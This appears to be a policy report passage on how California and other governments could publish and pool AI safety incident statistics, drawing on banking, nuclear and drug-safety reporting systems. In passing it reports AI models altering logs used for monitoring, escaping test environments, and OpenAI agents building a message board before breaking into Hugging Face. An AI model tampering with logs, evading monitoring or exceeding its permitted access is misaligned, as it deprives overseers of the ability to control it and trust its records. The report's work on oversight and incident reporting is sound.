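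Short written findings may be more useful than tables while the numbers are this small. The word "aggregated" may prevent Cal OES from describing an individual incident, but the office could still explain what several incidents had in common, for example that the models had altered logs their developers relied on for monitoring.

### How press reports undo anonymity

Removing a company's name does little to hide its identity if readers already know about the event. Suppose the annual report lists one incident from July 2026 that involved internal use. Many readers would think of OpenAI and Hugging Face. If the same row also recorded that the developer had ignored an earlier warning, they would treat that as a new fact about OpenAI.

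Readers who assume that an incident in the July row is the Hugging Face intrusion might also be wrong. State officials said that the intrusion did not meet California's threshold, so the incident would probably be something else. Readers would then blame OpenAI for another company's failure, and OpenAI could not easily correct the mistake because Cal OES could not name the right company. Giving only the year would reduce both risks, but it would make trends harder to follow.

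With three states publishing reports, a reader could also find in one report figures that another state withheld. Under the states' shared definition, developers will often report the same event to all three. California and New York should both publish figures for 2027 at the start of 2028. If California withheld the split by type but gave the split by internal use, and New York did the opposite, a reader could get both splits by combining the reports. The offices would need to agree in advance on which figures to withhold.

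### What a low count means

The number in the annual report depends on four things:

> incidents reported = events × share noticed × share that meet the definition × share of those reported

Here "events" means all the occasions when a model evaded a control or caused harm, whether or not anyone noticed. Very different years can produce the same count:

| Reason for the low count | Events | Noticed | Meet the definition | Reported | Count |
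|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few events | 6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 3 |
| High threshold | 60 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 3 |
| Missed and unreported incidents | 60 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 3 |

If the incident count for 2026 is low, the best-supported explanation is a high reporting threshold. The Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A count of zero in the first annual report would therefore be weak evidence that developers kept control of their models.

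Under-reporting is harder to judge. Mission Local reports that state lawmakers find it "unclear" whether AI companies are following state law. Cal OES could compare its files with incidents in the news and publish how many events it believes a developer should have reported but didn't.

A rising count is just as ambiguous. A developer that starts monitoring all its internal tests will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the count could rise in a year when safety improved. It could also rise by chance. If incidents happen independently at an average of three a year, about one year in 12 will have six or more, and about one in five will have fewer than two. Real incidents tend to cluster because many copies of a model share the same flaw, so the count would probably vary more than this. An assessor should not treat a change from three to six as a trend.

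### Denominators

A count of incidents is much easier to interpret alongside a measure of the activity in which they could have occurred. Suppose reported incidents double from three to six while developers' use of AI agents grows from 10 million to 100 million monitored hours. The rate falls by 80%, from 0.3 to 0.06 incidents per million hours, but a reader with only the counts would conclude that the problem had become worse.

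SB 53 does not require developers to report hours of use, and some would object that the figure reveals how they run their business. Cal OES could ask developers to report it voluntarily and publish only a rounded total for all of them. The hours should cover only monitored use, because more unmonitored use adds risk without adding any chance of finding an incident.

Cal OES could supply simpler context from its own files, such as how many developers filed anything and how many reports it received, reviewed and accepted as critical safety incidents. The annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so if developers report ten doubtful events out of caution and Cal OES rejects them all, the official count could be zero even though the office learned a good deal.

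It would also help if every developer with nothing to report confirmed this each year. Without this confirmation, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that searched its logs and found nothing from one that never looked. A false confirmation could expose a large developer to a penalty.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

Comparing counts between countries is harder still, because each law defines incidents differently. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a standard form that any government could use. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor and its database of product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

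- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Many answers come from fixed lists, so they are easy to count. The severity list runs from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. The message board that OpenAI's agents built before they broke into Hugging Face would probably qualify as a hazard, although California would not count it.

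This distinction resolves the inconsistent use of "incident". Wei and Heim use the word for events that caused or could have caused harm, the OECD uses it only for events that caused harm, and California's definition is far narrower. A minister comparing three national totals could easily miss the difference. With the OECD's scale, an assessor could compare only the levels that every country collects, such as serious incidents and disasters.

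The form has weaknesses as a basis for statistics. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the developer are all optional, so a government that required only the minimum could not sort its incidents by when or where they happened. The form also has no question about internal use. Perset and colleagues allow governments to make more questions mandatory, and any government that wants to publish annual figures should make the date mandatory first.

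The framework standardizes what officials record, but it does not change which events companies must report. Even if California used all 29 questions, its total would still leave out most of what the OECD calls incidents. The framework also does not give anyone the right to see confidential reports. When the framework appeared, the OECD's monitor gathered its cases from news coverage, with public submissions planned for later, so it mostly misses what companies keep private.

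The EU has adopted the idea only in part. In its draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission seeks to align incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But the guidance excludes serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, the incidents that matter most for assessing the most capable AI.

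Governments could also make their counts comparable by agreeing on which incidents are serious enough to report to one another. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed a shared framework. If several governments applied the same criteria, each could publish the number of incidents that met them.

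Neither the OECD's form nor California's has everything an assessor would need in a set of annual figures:

| Field | What an assessor could learn | Does California collect it? | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, published by quarter or year | Changes over time | Yes | Optional |
| Type of incident | What went wrong | Yes | Partly, through type of harm |
| Severity, including near misses | How much the legal threshold leaves out | No | Mandatory |
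| Internal or other use | Whether problems appear before release | Yes | No |
| The model's task and autonomy | Which uses are riskiest | No | Optional |
| Who noticed the incident, and how quickly | How well monitoring works | No | No |
| Action taken | Whether the developer responded | No | Optional |
| Reports received, reviewed and accepted | How officials apply the definition | Yes, from its own files | No |
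| Developers covered, and how many confirmed they had no incidents | Possible under-reporting | Only in part | No |
| Hours of monitored use | The rate of incidents | No | No |

Cal OES already has enough information to fill in four of the ten rows in the report due in January. It could collect the information for most of the others by adding questions to its form. If developers leave the added questions blank, the office could publish how many answered each one.

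## International pools of confidential data in banking, nuclear power and drug safety

The annual reports from California, New York and Illinois will each draw on one state's files, and assessors will have to combine the figures themselves. In some older industries, national authorities send confidential records to a shared international host, which combines them under agreed rules about who may read what. Three of these pools cover the largest banks, nuclear power plants and the side effects of medicines. An AI pool could copy parts of each, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made these pools possible.

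### The largest banks

During the 2008 financial crisis, each country's bank supervisors knew how much their own banks could lose if a firm like Lehman Brothers failed, but nobody knew the total. Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, traces the solution to a simple table made a few years earlier, when Hsu, later a senior US bank regulator, worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Staff there and at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had noticed that large banks were buying loss protection from the same few insurers. They gave each bank a row and each insurer a column, and found the totals "eye-opening".

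Suppose banks in three countries have bought $6 billion, $9 billion and $5 billion of protection from an insurer that has $12 billion to pay claims. Each supervisor, knowing only its own country's figure, would conclude that the insurer can pay. The supervisors have to combine their figures to see that the insurer could owe $20 billion, which is more than it has.

Supervisors from several countries used the same layout in 2008 to find exposures that their banks shared, and again in 2011, when fears of a Greek default spread through Europe. In 2013 they moved the work to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks in Basel, which set up the International Data Hub. The hub is based on arrangements among the supervisors and on recommendations about gaps in financial data that the G20 governments endorsed after the crisis, rather than on a treaty of its own.

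By October 2023, 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions were providing data, including 25 of the roughly 30 that regulators class as globally systemically important. The banks report details of their credit, funding and balance sheets to national authorities, whose analysts compile the data and send it to Basel.

BIS shares the data with only two groups. Designated staff at the banks' home supervisors receive confidential reports. Designated staff at selected international institutions sometimes receive special reports with aggregate figures, but only if all of those supervisors approve. Hsu names the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, among the recipients of aggregated reports.

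The IMF's position here is the closest existing parallel to an international AI assessor's. It regularly publishes assessments of global financial stability for nearly 200 governments, and the hub gives IMF staff confidential evidence but no individual bank's file. However, under this arrangement any one jurisdiction can block a report. If 11 authorities each approved 95% of requests independently, all 11 would approve only 57% of requests. The real rate is probably higher because the authorities can settle objections in advance.

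The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also publishes a separate set of statistics for the public. Central banks collect returns from the banks in their countries, add them up and send the totals to the BIS in Basel, which publishes figures such as how much banks in one country have lent to borrowers in another. Anyone can cite these totals, but each bank's return stays with its national authority.

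The hub's main known weakness is its limited coverage. Hsu warned that companies outside banking, especially technology companies, were bringing new risks into finance, and that authorities still lacked a full view of the system. Silicon Valley Bank, whose collapse in March 2023 started a wider panic, was not a globally systemically important bank. An AI pool limited to models above a computing threshold would likewise miss any risks from models below it.

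### The IMF's exception for companies

Under Article VIII of its founding treaty, the IMF can also require member governments to provide national figures on subjects such as reserves, trade and prices. But members need not provide these "in such detail that the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed". The IMF can try to get more information by agreement.

Governments might accept a similar rule for AI more readily than a duty to hand over documents. The UN Panel would gain a right to national figures, and governments could still protect their developers. But the exception would cover much more in AI than it does in economics. A country's export figures combine the sales of thousands of companies, while a French figure on frontier models might describe only Mistral, so a government could withhold nearly everything without breaking the rule.

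False figures from AI developers would also be harder to detect than false economic statistics, because outsiders can't count how often agents have escaped from a company's test environment. Outsiders can check prices, and in 2013 the IMF censured Argentina over its official inflation and growth statistics after private economists had published much higher estimates of inflation.

### Nuclear power plants

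The nuclear industry's pool, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), collects incident reports, so it is closer to AI incident reporting than the banking hub is. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) established it in 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island the following year gave governments another reason to support it. In 1983 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened the system to all of its members with nuclear power programs, and the two agencies have run it together since.

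The nuclear Incident Reporting System's original legal basis is OECD's *Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*, a non-binding recommendation that governments have their authorities exchange incident reports "in accordance with their own rules". The Convention on Nuclear Safety later obliged its parties to ensure that important experience is shared with international bodies. Even so, NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes reporting as voluntary. A national coordinator decides whether an event is of international interest.

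Under the OECD's guidelines, a country sends either a short report within a month or a detailed one, normally within three months. A short report should be followed by a detailed one. The detailed report has 12 items, including the state of the plant when the incident began, how staff detected it, its possible causes and the actions taken. California's incident form does not have to include any of these. Participants can ask for more information through the NEA's secretariat, which sends the answer to all participants. The secretariat can also approach a country about an incident it learned of from another source.

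The reporting criteria include near misses, recurring incidents and series of individually unimportant events. The message board that OpenAI's agents built before the Hugging Face intrusion would easily meet criteria like these. The current rules fill 70 pages in IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022) and another 106 in IAEA's *Manual for IRS Coding* (2022). Analysts use the codes to find similar events in different countries.

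The OECD's guidelines set two levels of secrecy:

- **Restricted.** This is the normal level. The authority that receives a report decides who else in its country may read it, as long as they use it for "official purposes".
- **Confidential.** Only the organizations or people on an agreed list receive the report. Anyone who wants to pass it on needs permission from the country that sent it.

An AI pool could use the same two levels, keeping most reports at the lower one and limiting those that describe an unpatched security flaw to a short list of readers. The guidelines also let a country without a nuclear plant receive the reports as an observer if it promises to contribute its own should it ever build one. Most UN members have no frontier developer, so a similar rule would let them read AI incident reports without having anything to send. The IAEA's *Improving the International System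 for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) notes that minor events nearly always precede a serious nuclear accident, and that information about them is particularly valuable to countries with only a few plants.

The public cannot read the reports. According to the NEA and IAEA, this restriction encourages the nuclear community to be open about the details of incidents. The two agencies publish a digest about every three years, and the one for 2015 to 2017 drew on 246 reports. Experts from the participating countries met twice in 2018 to sort the reports, identify common causes and write up the lessons. They attributed 62% of the events at least partly to human performance. The digest also summarizes six events individually, some with photographs and diagrams, so the agencies publish more than statistics even though the reports are confidential.

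According to the digest, the number of reports does not measure how safe plants are. Likewise, a count of AI incidents would not measure how safe models are.

| Year | Reports to the nuclear system |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 97 |
| 1985 | 231 |
| 2002 | 63 |
| 2010 | 86 |
| 2018 | 77 |

Reports to the nuclear incident reporting system fell by nearly three-quarters between 1985 and 2002. Plant safety did not improve by that much, so coordinators' choices about what to send probably explain much of the decline. The system has recently received about one report a year for every five reactors in the world. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, an excerpt from an engineering handbook, notes that countries often contribute out of proportion to their number of plants.

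The most serious complaint is that countries do not learn enough from what they share. The digest found events similar to those reported in earlier years, which suggests that the corrective measures had not always worked. NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015) repeats a list of weaknesses that an expert group had found in 2006, including a lack of strategic oversight and of international screening of reports to set priorities. It also says existing systems fail to provide follow-up information. In IAEA's *Report on Safety Lessons Learned from Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences Worldwide*, an agency official writes that insufficient use of past experience was still a root cause of some significant events.

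Slow publication would be a bigger problem in AI. The digest for 2015 to 2017 appeared in 2020. With the same delay, an AI digest published in 2026 would cover 2021 to 2023, a period that began before ChatGPT was released.

### Side effects of medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its drug-monitoring program in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. National centers collect reports of suspected side effects and send them to VigiBase, a global database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a self-funded Swedish foundation, has managed it since 1978 under an agreement between Sweden and the WHO. More than 180 countries and regions now belong to the program.

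Article 28c of Regulation 726/2004 requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to make all suspected side-effect reports from the EU promptly available to the WHO, as EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* explains. The EMA and the Uppsala center have agreed on conditions that protect personal data. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have no comparable clause, although the medicines law shows that one can be quite short.

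VigiBase gives different readers different amounts of detail.

| Reader | Available information | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National centers | Case reports from the program's members | Program rules on use |
| Researchers and companies, for a fee | Extracts with many of the details of individual reports | No narratives, medical histories or lab results; regions and age groups instead of countries and exact ages |
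| General public | Totals on the VigiAccess website | Search by substance only; results grouped by continent and age group |

According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches*, data protection law and agreements among the program's members limit paid extracts. According to the center's *VigiAccess API*, a paid version of the public service also allows searches by side effect, and the center sets all its fees to recover costs.

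The center recommends using the data to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because the reports contain duplicates and biases and many side effects go unreported. The WHO also warns in FDAnews' *WHO Database Keeps Track of Adverse Drug Reactions* that nobody can calculate how often a side effect occurs from the database, because it does not show how many patients took the drug.

A large pool can still reveal a problem by comparing reports with one another. Suppose a database has a million reports, of which 2,000 mention a certain drug and 5,000 mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of reports that mention both would be

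> 2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10

If 40 reports mention both, researchers have a reason to investigate. An AI pool with ten or twenty reports would be too small for this kind of calculation, so its analysts would have to read each report closely.

They would also need the report narratives, which VigiBase removes. A side-effect report is still useful without its narrative because the drug's name and the reaction provide most of the information, but an AI incident report might be left with only a date and a category. The most sensitive details in a medical report concern the patient, whom officials can make hard to identify, while those in an AI report concern the company's systems and the model's abilities, which are what scientists want to know about.

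### How AI compares

| | Bank hub | Nuclear system | VigiBase | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms or sites | About 30 banks | More than 400 reactors | Thousands of drug makers | Perhaps 5 to 15 developers of the most capable models |
| Authorities that contribute, or could | 11 jurisdictions | 37 countries in 2022 | More than 180 countries and regions | EU, California and China; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
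| Common reporting form | Yes | Yes | Yes | OECD proposal |
| Host | BIS | IAEA and NEA | Uppsala center, for the WHO | None |
| Access for scientists | Staff of selected institutions, in aggregate | Some | Paid extracts and public totals | Only the EU's own panel, on request |

The small number of AI developers does not rule out a pool, since the bank hub works with about 30 companies. The hub can work with so few because only supervisors read its detailed reports. An AI pool would also have to choose whether to restrict detailed reports to officials or share them more widely.

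The shortage of authorities that could contribute is a greater obstacle. In the bank hub, each home authority contributes information about its own banks. Most leading AI developers are American, but no federal law requires them to file safety reports with the US government. The states and the EU have such reporting laws, and their authorities will often receive reports from the same companies about the same events. A pool of these incident reports would therefore contain many duplicates, as VigiBase does, and officials would need a shared reference number for each event.

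The authorities' other files would complement one another better. The AI Office has companies' forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and California has the same companies' summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use. Officials who could read both might notice that a developer had told the AI Office to expect a dangerous model within a year but had told California almost nothing about it. Unlike the bank hub, which adds up the same information about different companies, an AI pool would mostly combine different information about each company.

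California's need-to-know rule would probably prevent this comparison, so New York's office would be a better first partner for the AI Office under Article 78(5) of the AI Act. Two authorities would make a very small pool, but they could test a form and secrecy rules before others joined.

A common form would be the easiest condition to meet, because governments could adopt the OECD's 29 questions or the nuclear system's 12 items with small changes. A common reporting threshold matters more. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, while California officials considered it below their threshold. If authorities pooled only what current laws require, they might have almost nothing to send. The nuclear system received 97 reports in its first full year, partly because its criteria included near misses.

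### A host that rivals would accept

The nuclear system's members include the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan, so political rivalry alone does not prevent governments from sharing safety reports. Having two hosts, the NEA and the IAEA, probably helps. The NEA started the system among mostly Western countries, and the IAEA extended it during the Cold War to countries that would never have joined the OECD. When the NEA suspended Russia in 2022, Russia remained a member of the IAEA.

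AI could follow the same path. The OECD already runs an incident monitor and has drafted a common form, so it could host a pool for its members, and a UN body could later open it to China and others. Another option is the Uppsala center's model, in which one country hosts an independent foundation and an international organization gives it a mandate. This would be quicker than creating a new agency, but the foundation would need government funding, because selling extracts from AI incident reports would be unwise and would attract few customers.

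The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on military secrecy. A report about a faulty diesel generator helps other plants and has no military value, but a report that an AI model found an unknown flaw in widely used software is a safety warning that also shows rival militaries what the model can do. Governments might share reports about agents that alter logs or evade monitoring, since these describe failures of control, but they would probably share details of cyberattacks only with close allies. Even without those details, a global pool could help assessors compare how often different developers lose control of their models.

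Rival governments would also have to believe that sharing benefited them. Nuclear operators know that an accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them. AI companies face a similar risk, and the Hugging Face intrusion led to demands for regulation of the whole industry. But the companies also compete to release the most capable model, and a detailed account of one company's failure could save its rivals months of work.

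### What scientists could see

Outside scientists have very different access to the three pools. They are excluded from the bank hub but can buy extracts from VigiBase. The nuclear system is in between. IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* lists research institutes and technical universities among the organizations the system is meant to serve, but each country decides who may use it. Vital et al. (2020) analyzed 293 restricted reports of events from 2010 to 2019 at pressurized-water reactors like Brazil's and published their conclusions in a scientific journal. Assessors can cite such a study even though they can't read the reports behind it.

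An AI pool could arrange such studies regularly. A European network of nuclear regulators already has analysts who write studies on particular topics from the restricted reports. A similar team for AI could compare every reported case in which a model tampered with its logs, explain what the cases had in common and publish the result without naming companies. The UN Panel could then cite the study like any other research. Readers would still have to trust the analysts, but the analysts could publish their method and how many reports they had read.

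If the UN Panel wanted to see confidential material itself, the bank hub's rule, which gives access to designated staff, would suit it better than the nuclear system's. The Panel has a secretariat whose staff already work under UN rules on sensitive documents. A few of them could receive aggregate reports and brief the 40 members within agreed limits. The members would then know less than the staff advising them, which is awkward for a scientific body, but a regulator would find this much easier to accept than sharing the reports with all 40 members, who come from 37 countries.

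Officials could start by meeting before anyone agreed on a database. Hsu thought the main benefit of the bank hub's reports came from the questions and conversations involved in producing them. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes a week of meetings in 2025 at which representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events and considered whether something similar could happen in their own countries. Secrecy laws would limit what an official from the AI Office could tell one from New York, but the two could discuss public incidents and explain how each would classify them.

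### Proposals for an AI pool and the Paris Call

The idea of copying these systems dates back to at least December 2023, when a UN advisory body on AI suggested that reporting could draw on the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the WHO's on disease surveillance. It also compared the task with protecting the financial system from shocks that spread between banks. In its final report in September 2024, the body recommended creating a scientific panel first and said governments might later need an international agency with monitoring powers. Governments have since set up the UN Panel but no pool of confidential records.

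AI developers have their own small pool. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Nuclear operators have a similar private exchange through the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Members can be more candid in these exchanges than in reports to a regulator because they do not expect a fine, but assessors cannot see the information unless the companies publish it.

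The most recent step by governments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

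The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the more detailed wording is weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories also recognize the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration does not commit anyone to create a pool, and it sets no deadline, reporting form or host.

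The reference to early signs still improves on California's law, which mostly applies only after deaths or enormous damage. If the signatories adopted early signs as a reporting criterion, it would cover events like the agents' message board. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, a word missing from the Canadian copy. An alert would be much more useful to an assessor if someone other than the developer had checked it.

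The list of signatories is a bigger problem than the wording, because the governments that promised to share information are mostly not the ones that receive it by law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The European Commission and California did not sign either. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed and belong to the EU, but the Commission's AI Office holds the main files on frontier models.

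OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, however, and they can share their own incident reports without a regulator's permission. In the short term, the Call could therefore work best as a way for companies to report to governments. The signatories could ask both companies to send every participating government the same report they send to the AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has the technical staff to examine such reports, could write a joint summary for publication.

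Assessors may get more from the signatories' promise, also in the declaration, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. The repository could include test protocols, risk assessments and stress test results, and the UN Panel could use it without handling confidential material. The signatories would still decide which findings were too sensitive to include, so it would help if they also listed the tests whose results they withheld.
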